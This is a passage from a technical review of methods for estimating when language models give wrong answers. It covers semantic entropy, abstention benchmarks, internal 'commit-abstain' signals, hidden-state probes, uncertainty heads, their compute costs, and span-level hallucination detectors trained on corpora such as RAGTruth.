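Entropy depends only on how the answers are spread over different meanings, so it cannot show which meaning is true. Suppose a generator has learned a common misconception from its training text and repeats it in all ten samples. Step 3 then produces one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A correct answer repeated in all ten samples would also score 0, and taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help tell the two apart.

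Farquhar and colleagues write that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. They still counted every kind of error in their tests, and took the method's good results as a sign that confabulation was a major source of mistakes in the models of the time. The share of mistakes that are confabulations can differ from one model to the next, and a developer can't determine it from the entropy scores alone.

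*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, by a group at Oxford, describes a case where consistent errors were common. When Qwen3 4B answered TriviaQA questions, many of its answers, including both right and wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. The researchers call these errors "confidently wrong".

Tied entropy scores limit how far a threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose 40 out of 100 answers have zero entropy and 8 of those 40 are wrong. A threshold has to release all 40 or none, so even the strictest setting that answers anything has a selective risk of 20%. That is too high for a hospital that can tolerate only 5%. The Oxford group found a similar limit with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where no entropy score brought the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question.

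### Adding a signal about correctness

To address this, they added a score that, unlike entropy, depends on whether the answer is true. They trained a probe on the generator's hidden state just before it starts to write, using labels that marked each answer right or wrong. Then they fitted a small formula that weights the probe's estimate and the entropy. The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each could add information the other lacked. Among Qwen's zero-entropy answers, for example, the probe's scores varied, and wrong answers often got higher risk scores.

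The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. These were TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which consists of multiple-choice medical exam questions converted to open-ended ones. Each dataset supplied 700 questions for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing.

On TriviaQA, combining the scores raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910. AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a cautious developer cares mostly about the answers ranked least likely to be wrong. The researchers therefore also set target error rates between 5% and 30%, chose a threshold for each, and measured how far the error rate on the test questions was from the target. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, first with semantic entropy alone and then with the probe added.

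| Generator | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 7.3 → 9.5 | 33.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 → 7.7 | 19.7 → 38.9 | 59.8 → 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 → 5.7 | 9.4 → 7.9 | 51.9 → 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 7.1 → 6.1 | 19.6 → 53.2 |

The improvement for Gemma on TriviaQA is large, but the gap shrank in only five of the twelve cases. The oddest result is for Qwen on BioASQ, where adding the probe very slightly improved the overall ranking but doubled the gap at low targets. With 150 test questions, a system with a strict threshold may release only a few answers, so some of these differences are surely noise. The measure also counts a system that releases nothing as having released everything, which inflates the figures for MedicalQA, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time.

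The probe more clearly helped the scores that take little compute. Adding it to the averaged token probability cut the mean gap on TriviaQA from 18.9 points to 6.2, but the probe alone reached 6.1, so nearly all of the improvement came from the probe. On BioASQ, the combination did better than either alone, with a gap of 15.8 points against 27.8 for token probability and 21.5 for the probe.

There is a good case for adding a correctness signal where sampling takes too much compute or where a model repeats its errors, but a weak case for adding one as a general rule. A developer would have to test the signal on their own generator and at the error rate they need. The results also come from small models and short answers.

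### How the strongest models decide for themselves

In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, their collection of 20 datasets, which includes questions that ask about unknown future events, rest on false premises or leave out a necessary detail. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

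Those models are now well out of date. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience that November to test factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At launch, the best models scored barely above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

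Scores have risen a great deal since then, mainly because models answer more questions correctly. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this primarily to higher accuracy. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, answered more questions but scored the same. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, against 65.4% for Fable 5. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 72.6% wrongly instead of abstaining, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Per hundred questions, that is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which offset each other in the score.

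Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. On factual questions without sources, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, and this lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on v1.1 of the benchmark, with 79% right and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

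Of the questions they don't get right, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 answer only 4% wrongly, the lowest rate on the test. A low rate proves little by itself, since the lowest on the test's earlier version, 1%, belonged to a model with only a billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. But at 4%, these versions of Gemini 4 give at most about four wrong answers per hundred questions, a third of Fable 5.2's number.

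Which behaviour is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.2's tendency to answer suits a test that deducts only 1 point per error. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with Gemini 4's 4% rate that got only half the questions right would get 2 wrong and score slightly more, 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. A user who wants Fable's knowledge with Gemini's caution needs another way to decide when Fable should abstain, and a separate threshold is one option.

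### A warning that doesn't change the answer

Many of these failures would be impossible to fix if the generator contained no sign that it was about to go wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three collections of questions, each of which mixes answerable questions with one unanswerable kind: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

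They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into tokens that open an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all the rest. The margin is then

Δ = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

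A model leans towards answering when its margin Δ, the logit of the most probable answering token minus that of the most probable abstaining token, is zero or more. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which means the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

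The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across all 30 combinations of model and collection, where 0.5 is chance. But on average it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The margin on those questions was usually lower than on answerable ones, but it did not fall below zero.

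To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and from the sublayers that process each token separately. Each of these components adds its output to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions, where positive terms favour answering and negative terms favour abstaining.

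Nguyen and colleagues then gave each component a setting between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They pushed all the settings towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. Most settings moved as pushed. The components whose settings resisted make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

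Within the circuit, components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. By the time the later components act, the margin is often too high for them to reverse. Removing the later components made models answer in 17.1% of cases where they had abstained, while 7.8% of cases changed from answering to abstaining. These two labels are slightly oversimplified, because removing the components that promote answering also mostly produced more answers. It also made the model worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so those components seem to carry much of that distinction as well as promote answering.

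Strengthening the late components does not solve the problem. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified them moderately, the models became more reluctant to answer in general. They answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also abstained on more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

Reading the components worked much better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a question was answerable from the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components, plus a few summary statistics such as their average. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin. Abstentions on answerable questions fell to 12.7%. Part of this gain could come from a better threshold, since the margin's was fixed at zero, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose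 from 0.782 to 0.864. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time, about as often as the margin rule.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.53 on this task, close to guessing. This is likely because a model can give the same unsupported answer, or the same "I don't know", in every sample.

A model's internal state often contains evidence that a question can't be answered, but the model answers anyway. A detector called HaMI, which reads the full hidden states instead of selected components, made the right decision 79.2% of the time, so a developer can get most of the benefit without locating a circuit. On two collections that the circuit-based network wasn't trained on, that network's advantage over the margin shrank to 6.9 points, though it was still ahead with every model. These results cover only questions that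 nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the same components can be used to distinguish a remembered date from an invented one when the question does have an answer, such as a stranger's birthday.

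## How does an estimator read the generator's internal states?

Many estimators read numbers the generator has already computed, including the network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on circuit components. Most are probes, which learn from labelled examples, so their usefulness depends on both the quality of the labels and what the hidden states contain.

In the 2022 work that introduced P(True), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues also trained language models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states to recognise false statements. Their method, SAPLMA, became a common baseline. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, which, as described earlier, replace sampling and take less computation. These probes need no labels of right and wrong, but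 they are likely to miss consistent errors, as semantic entropy itself does. All three methods give one score to a whole question, statement or answer, so they don't show which details of a long answer are wrong.

### Labelling invented details

Obeso and colleagues wanted a score for every token, so they needed labels showing which words were wrong. They had five open models write long answers to questions about science, law, medicine, history and other subjects. Some prompts asked for biographies, cited research or the facts of famous US court cases. Every prompt also asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent details.

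Claude 4 Sonnet then checked each answer using web search. It copied out every name, date, number, citation or similar item, looked for evidence, and marked the item as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues treated an item as hallucinated unless Claude marked it as supported. An item had to be correct in its context as well as real, so a genuine scientist credited with someone else's discovery should count as an error. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so a program discarded any item that didn't match the answer word for word.

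A name or date has a clear start and end in the generator's answer, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears. Fact-checking systems often rewrite the answer as a list of separate claims instead, and these no longer match the tokens the generator wrote.

To check the labels, a person searched for evidence on 50 randomly chosen items and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert mistakes such as wrong dates. Claude caught 729 of the 904 inserted errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the items from unaltered text as hallucinated.

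Claude correctly labelled every altered item that it picked out, so the 175 errors it missed were all ones it never picked out. In training, such errors would end up among the ordinary words, which have little weight. The false positives probably do more damage. If 200 of 1,000 items are wrong and Claude labels all 200 correctly, then at a false positive rate of 15.8% it would also mark 126 of the 800 genuine items as hallucinated, and nearly 40% of its "hallucinated" labels would be mistaken.

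A probe can learn from labels with scattered mistakes. But the tests on long answers also score the probe against Claude's labels, so mistakes in those labels make its measured performance less accurate. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 labelled 224 test answers instead, the measured AUROC rose by about 0.01.

### From a hidden state to a probability

The simplest probe that Obeso and colleagues trained computes

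p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in a token's hidden state, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated item. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a hidden state had only three numbers, 3, −1 and 1.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 1 and a constant of −2, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.4, and σ would turn it into a probability of 0.80.

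The probe takes the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the generator. In Llama-3.3-70B, that state has 8,192 numbers, so the estimator has 8,193 learned values, compared with the generator's 70 billion.

A label covers a whole item, but the error may lie in only part of it. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. If p is the probe's probability that a token is hallucinated, the usual training loss for that token is −ln p if its label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − p) if not. Suppose the phrase has four tokens, all labelled "hallucinated", and the probe gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The losses add up to 6.3, and almost all of that comes from the low scores the probe gave to "born in 20", which contains no error.

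Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second loss that looks only at the highest probability in each item:

total loss = (1 − ω) × token losses + ω × item losses

In the example, the item loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, because it depends only on the highest token score. For a supported item, the loss is therefore low only if every token scores low. The setting ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the token losses provide a steady signal from every word, and later the item losses let the probe concentrate on the most informative token. In the token losses, tokens inside items count ten times as much as ordinary words because ordinary words are far more numerous.

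### How well the probes find invented details

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a version of the probe that also adds small trainable adjustments to the generator.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
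| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training examples from HealthBench or MATH, so those results show some ability to handle new material. The mathematics result is surprising because the training labels concerned facts such as names and dates. It is also less uniform than the table suggests, since semantic entropy slightly beat the linear probe on mathematics with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 0.852 to 0.845.

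The TriviaQA scores are inflated because Obeso and colleagues removed the borderline cases. They had each model answer every question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time.

Semantic entropy may do badly on long answers because varied continuations don't necessarily mean that the generator is guessing. For each item, the generator wrote ten new continuations from the point just before it, and a truthful biography can continue in many directions.

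At a threshold that flags 10% of genuine items, the adapter version caught 72% of the hallucinated items on LongFact, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. In an answer with 40 genuine items and 10 invented ones, the adapter version would flag about seven of the invented items and four of the genuine ones. These figures count only the items that Claude picked out, so they exclude false alarms on ordinary words, which could occur in a running system.

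Labelled examples, which entropy doesn't use, may explain part of the probes' advantage, but a further experiment suggests that they don't explain all of it. Obeso and colleagues asked each model whether particular sentences in its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They then trained the models on labelled examples to answer this yes-or-no question, and the scores hardly improved. A different prompt or training set might have worked better, but here the labels were much more useful for training a probe than for training the model to judge itself in words.

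The kind of text the labels came from also mattered. Probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below trivia-trained probes on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers, however many training examples they had. A developer therefore can't avoid labelling long answers by using cheap trivia labels.

### Letting the probe alter the generator

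A linear probe can use only information that the hidden states already hold in a simple form. The adapter version adds small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters (LoRA), to the generator's earlier layers. Training adjusts these along with the probe to make errors easier to detect from the hidden states, but the adapters also affect what the generator writes.

To limit this effect, Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. The version they recommend uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities, P, have moved from the original's, Q:

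KL = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

The divergence is zero if the original and adapted models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the adapted model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044.

The KL penalty makes a large difference with Llama-3.1-8B. The adapter scores above came from the default setting, which used only a weak penalty of another kind. In that setting, the average divergence was 0.050, and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in only 34% of comparisons. With a strong KL penalty, the divergence fell to 0.005 and the adapted model won 53% of comparisons. Its score on a general knowledge test matched the original's, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. With the strong penalty, a developer can therefore get most of the benefit of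 an adapter without noticeably worse answers.

### Reading text from other models

A probe can read the internal states of a model other than the one that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues passed answers from each of their five models through the other four, each with its own adapter and probe. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same probe's score on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from larger models were harder to check, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise a correct but obscure fact. The larger models also had larger adapters, which may partly explain why their probes did better.

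This finding fits the earlier evidence that a generator is not necessarily the best model for evaluating its own answers. It also means developers can share labels across models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B worked almost as well when its training answers came from Llama-3.1-8B as when they came from Mistral. The drawback is the extra computation, since the second model has to process the whole answer.

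### Errors without a wrong name

Some false statements get the relation between real things wrong, as when a biography wrongly reports that a real chemist joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946. Claude often labelled a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes had some training on false relations. But the median labelled item was only five tokens long, and Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as a central limitation.

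Their labels also don't target faulty reasoning or text that contradicts a supplied document. They consider the probes too unreliable for practical use, partly because of their results from using the scores to halt answers.

### Uncertainty heads

Labelling whole claims is another way to deal with false relations. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained small add-on networks, called uncertainty heads, to score each claim in a long answer. These heads are separate from the generator's attention heads.

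An uncertainty head reads two kinds of information about each token, without changing the generator. The first is the weight that each of the generator's attention heads gives to the few tokens just before that token, usually the previous two. The second is a list of the highest probabilities the generator assigned when choosing the token. The uncertainty head compresses these numbers, marks which tokens belong to the claim, and compares the tokens across the answer using one or two layers of its own. It then averages the results for the claim's tokens and turns the average into a probability that the claim is unsupported.

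For training, Mistral 7B wrote 3,300 biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o split them into 57,671 claims and reasoned step by step about each one before giving a one-word verdict. This cost about $100 for each generator. GPT-4o labelled the test answers in the same way, so the results partly measure how well the head predicts GPT-4o's verdicts.

Shelmanov and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, not AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the method flags. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of claims that are unsupported, so each result needs its own baseline. The table shows Mistral 7B's results after training on biographies alone.

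| Subject | Random | Best score without training labels | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Historical events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

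The head worked well on new subjects, though the requests were all similar, asking for a description of something famous. Adding training answers about other subjects, but not the one being tested, improved the scores by at most 0.02.

The head also worked in other languages. After training on English biographies by Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, where the best scores without training labels were 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31. *Gaokerena* (2026), a family of small Persian medical models, uses the same approach. Its training skips every token outside a claim, so the head does not learn from punctuation and headings.

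Hidden states were less useful than attention in these experiments. On held-out biographies, a head that used only hidden states scored 0.58, while one that used attention and token probabilities scored 0.64. Adding hidden states to the second head lowered its score to 0.59. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject matter, which a network can memorise instead of learning general signs of error.

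That doesn't contradict the good results from linear probes. An uncertainty head has about 10 million parameters, far more than a linear probe. It was trained only on biographies, while the probes for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 answers on many subjects. Obeso and colleagues didn't include uncertainty heads among their baselines, and the scores use different units, so we can't tell from these two studies which method is better.

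### More elaborate probes

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, tried to extract more from the hidden states by replacing the linear formula with a small neural network. They used the data that Obeso and colleagues had released. On LongFact, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. They scored single tokens instead of whole items, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Their results table gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy in every row where both appear, which suggests a mistake.

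A detector can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly when errors are rare. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to detect the exact token where a hallucination begins. In answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 265 of 10,985 test tokens were starting points. A neural probe that judged each token separately reached an AUROC of 0.90, but it found only 39% of the starting points, and only 32% of the tokens it flagged were correct. A more complex design that used the whole answer raised that share to 54% but found only 23% of the starting points. It also needs the words that come after a suspect token, so it can't flag an error as it appears.

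The first token of a hallucination matters for detection because the tokens after it may look normal. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Snel and Oh, who found that entropy identified the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC near 0.8 but was close to chance on later tokens. For example, once a generator has written the first half of an invented name, the second half may be easy to predict.

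To give a whole answer a single score, the developer has to choose which token's internal state to read. Earlier research found the strongest signal at the tokens that state the answer, but their positions aren't known when the system is running. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes reading the last token of the first sentence, because models often give the answer early. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found that the best layer to read depended on both the model and the questions, but usually lay between the middle and the end of the generator.

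Mrykhin and Malykh also inserted a few trainable vectors into the generator's input, as if they were extra tokens, and trained them together with a linear probe. With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, this raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. The inserted vectors alter the hidden states that follow, so a system must process the text a second time to leave the original answer unchanged. Both kinds of probe often performed close to chance on unfamiliar types of question.

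Reading more layers can also help. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five designs trained to judge whether LLaMA-2-7B's answers were faithful to a supplied passage. On 5,000 test answers, a small network given the average of all the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.74, while a design that compared tokens within each layer and then compared the layers reached 0.86. The training labels came from another language model, so they too were imperfect.

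### What it costs to run a probe

A probe reuses hidden states that the generator computes anyway, so it adds little computation. In experiments by Salehmohamed and colleagues, the generator took 4.33 seconds on average to write an answer, and the probe took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds to score it, at most 0.15% of the writing time.

An estimator that scores during generation repeats its computation at every token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured the delay from a probe that uses the same mechanism to screen for harmful content. With up to 32 requests running at once, the probe added less than 0.5% to the time for each token. When it also checked the prompt, the wait for the first token grew by about 1% to 2%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured a delay of 0.69 milliseconds on Llama-3.3-70B for a linear probe that runs once per prompt. That probe predicts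 whether the model needs a tool, but a linear probe for uncertainty uses the same arithmetic.

Larger or more numerous probes require more computation. *Undercurrent* (2026) ran eight small neural probes at once on GPT-2, an old and very small model, using an ordinary processor. They added 1.28 milliseconds to each token, or about 2.7%. The uncertainty heads added 4.9% to the total time, compared with 8.6% for the best method without training labels. The 4.9% excludes splitting the answer into claims, which Shelmanov and colleagues expect a small model to do with little computation.

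Attaching a probe also takes less memory than running a second language model. An uncertainty head takes about 40 megabytes. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a small Llama model with separate models that screen its prompts. The system with probes needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes, while the systems with a separate screening model needed 8.0 to 22.8.

Labelling thousands of answers and training the probe on them takes more work than running it. Mrykhin and Malykh needed 27 hours on a powerful graphics processor to train one of their larger probes, although a plain linear probe trains much faster.

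### Access to the internals

All these methods need access to a model's internal states. A company that runs its own generator has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open model. Customers who use a closed model through an API usually receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Because each model represents text differently, replacing the generator also requires training a new probe.

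An estimator can also use hidden states from a model other than the generator. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave a source document, a question and a finished answer to an open model they call the observer. The observer processes this text without generating any. A linear probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates whether any part of the answer lacks support in the source. The method doesn't use the generator's internal states, so it can check answers from a closed model.

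Rathmayr and colleagues tested the method on 2,700 answers by six generators, including GPT-4. AUROC ranged from 0.879 with an observer of 3 billion parameters to 0.894 with one of 14 billion. When they asked the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Training may explain part of this gap, since the probe had learned from 15,090 labelled answers and the question used no training examples, but the comparison shows that the hidden states held information that the observers' replies did not.

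This method does not depend on the generator, but its probe works only with the observer it was trained on. Even changing the observer's numerical precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Checking an answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, much longer than a probe takes when the hidden states are already available. The check also cannot start until the answer is complete.

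## How does an estimator judge groundedness from text alone?

Some estimators need only the question, any source documents and the finished answer, so one estimator can check answers from many generators, including closed ones.

If there is a source, the estimator compares the answer with it and judges only whether the answer is faithful to it, not whether the source is right. Without a source, the estimator has to check the answer's reasoning or rely on what it has learned about the questions a generator tends to get wrong.

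### Entailment checking and span labelling

Entailment checking tests whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that anyone who accepts the premise should accept the hypothesis too. For example, a source stating that a museum opened in 1954 and has two floors entails "The museum opened in the 1950s" and contradicts "The museum opened in 1961". It is neutral towards "Entry is free", which it neither supports nor contradicts. Semantic entropy uses the same test to decide whether two sampled answers mean the same thing.

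An entailment model classifies the hypothesis as a whole, so it doesn't show which words are unsupported. A span labeller marks those words. If the source supports everything in "The museum opened in 1961 and has two floors" except the year, the labeller should mark only "1961". Training it requires answers in which someone has marked the unsupported words.

### The RAGTruth corpus

Many span labellers train on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of answers generated from supplied sources. The name refers to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the generator along with the question. Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each completed the same 2,965 tasks, producing 17,790 answers. The tasks involved answering everyday questions using three retrieved passages, describing restaurants and nightlife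 venues based on structured data and reviews, and summarising news articles.

Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each answer, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on the spans. Overall, 43.1% of answers contained at least one hallucination. The share was 68.6% for the venue descriptions and about 30% for the other two tasks.

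The labels separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. In one evident conflict, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer gives 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures. Both of the answer's numbers appear in the passage, so checking only for matching numbers would miss the error.

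RAGTruth defines faithfulness strictly. If an answer says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention it, the claim counts as a hallucination even if it is true. So does a claim that there is no Wi-Fi when the source leaves the Wi-Fi field blank. Niu and colleagues gave both kinds of case an extra tag so that developers who want a looser definition can exclude them.

They measured detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

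F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When prompted to look for hallucinations, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 97.9% of the answers that contained one, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged did, for an F1 of 63.4%. On venue descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, about what it would have scored by flagging every description. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the corpus, reached an F1 of 78.7%. Finding the exact hallucinated spans was harder, with an F1 of 52.7% for the fine-tuned model and 28.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are now old, and a current model would probably do better from a prompt alone.

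Niu and colleagues also used the fine-tuned detector to choose between answers from two weak generators. When they picked one of the two at random, 52.4% of the chosen answers contained a hallucination. When they released an answer only if the detector found no hallucination in it, coverage was 73% (328 of 450 tasks) and selective risk fell to 19.3%.

### LettuceDetect

A detector can be much smaller than that. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained two versions of ModernBERT on RAGTruth, the larger with 396 million parameters. ModernBERT is an encoder, which represents every token in a text but doesn't generate text. Unlike a typical generator, it can use the words after a token as well as those before it.

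LettuceDetect checks an answer in three steps:

1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence, with markers between them. The limit is 4,096 tokens.
2. The encoder processes the sequence, and a final layer gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported.
3. It flags tokens with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans.

In training, each answer token has the label 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if not. Source and question tokens have no label and don't count towards the loss. In one training example, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, according to the source, but the answer describes it as splitting off the "highest 75%". Those words get a 1, and the correct words around them a 0.

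The larger version of LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 79.22% for whole answers on RAGTruth, slightly above the fine-tuned Llama 2 model, which is about 30 times its size. It beat Luna, an earlier encoder-based detector, which scored 65.4%. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, scored higher, at 83.9%. LettuceDetect can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU.

Its performance varied a lot between tasks, as the table shows in percentages.

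| Task | Precision, whole answers | Recall, whole answers | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 65.9 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 64.4 |
| Venue descriptions | 90.5 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 60.0 |
| News summaries | 64.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 44.6 |
| All | 80.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 58.9 |

Venue descriptions, where hallucinations are most common, raise LettuceDetect's overall score. A newspaper that used it to check summaries should expect it to miss more than four in ten of those with an error. LettuceDetect was designed to check finished answers, though *LettucePrevent* (2026) runs a token-level detector during generation.

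### Code and tool output

Coding assistants work from source code, test results and the output of other programs, which look very different from RAGTruth's passages. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built training and test data for these settings by adding errors to correct answers. For code, they started with real fixes from SWE-bench, a collection of user-reported problems in open-source software. A language model proposed a small change, such as a wrong value or a plausible name for a function that doesn't exist, and a program made the replacement, so the researchers knew exactly which characters were wrong. In the call "torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)", for example, the label covers only the invented name "set_active_device".

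The program rejected about half of the proposed changes to code, some because they altered too much of the answer and some because their supposedly invented names already appeared in the source.

A correct code fix may call a function from another file or an outside library. If the detector's input leaves out the function's definition, the detector can't distinguish it from an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions, taken from the code as it was before the fix, and documentation for outside libraries. A developer who deploys such a detector has to supply the same kind of evidence, or the detector will raise false alarms.

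They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small generative model, on this data together with RAGTruth and a multilingual collection. The model writes out each unsupported span with a category instead of labelling tokens, and a program finds that text in the answer. The table gives results on 2,015 code answers, about half of which contained an error.

| Detector | F1, spans | F1, whole answers |
|---|---|---|
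| New detector, 2 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Encoder trained on the same data | 0.51 | 0.77 |
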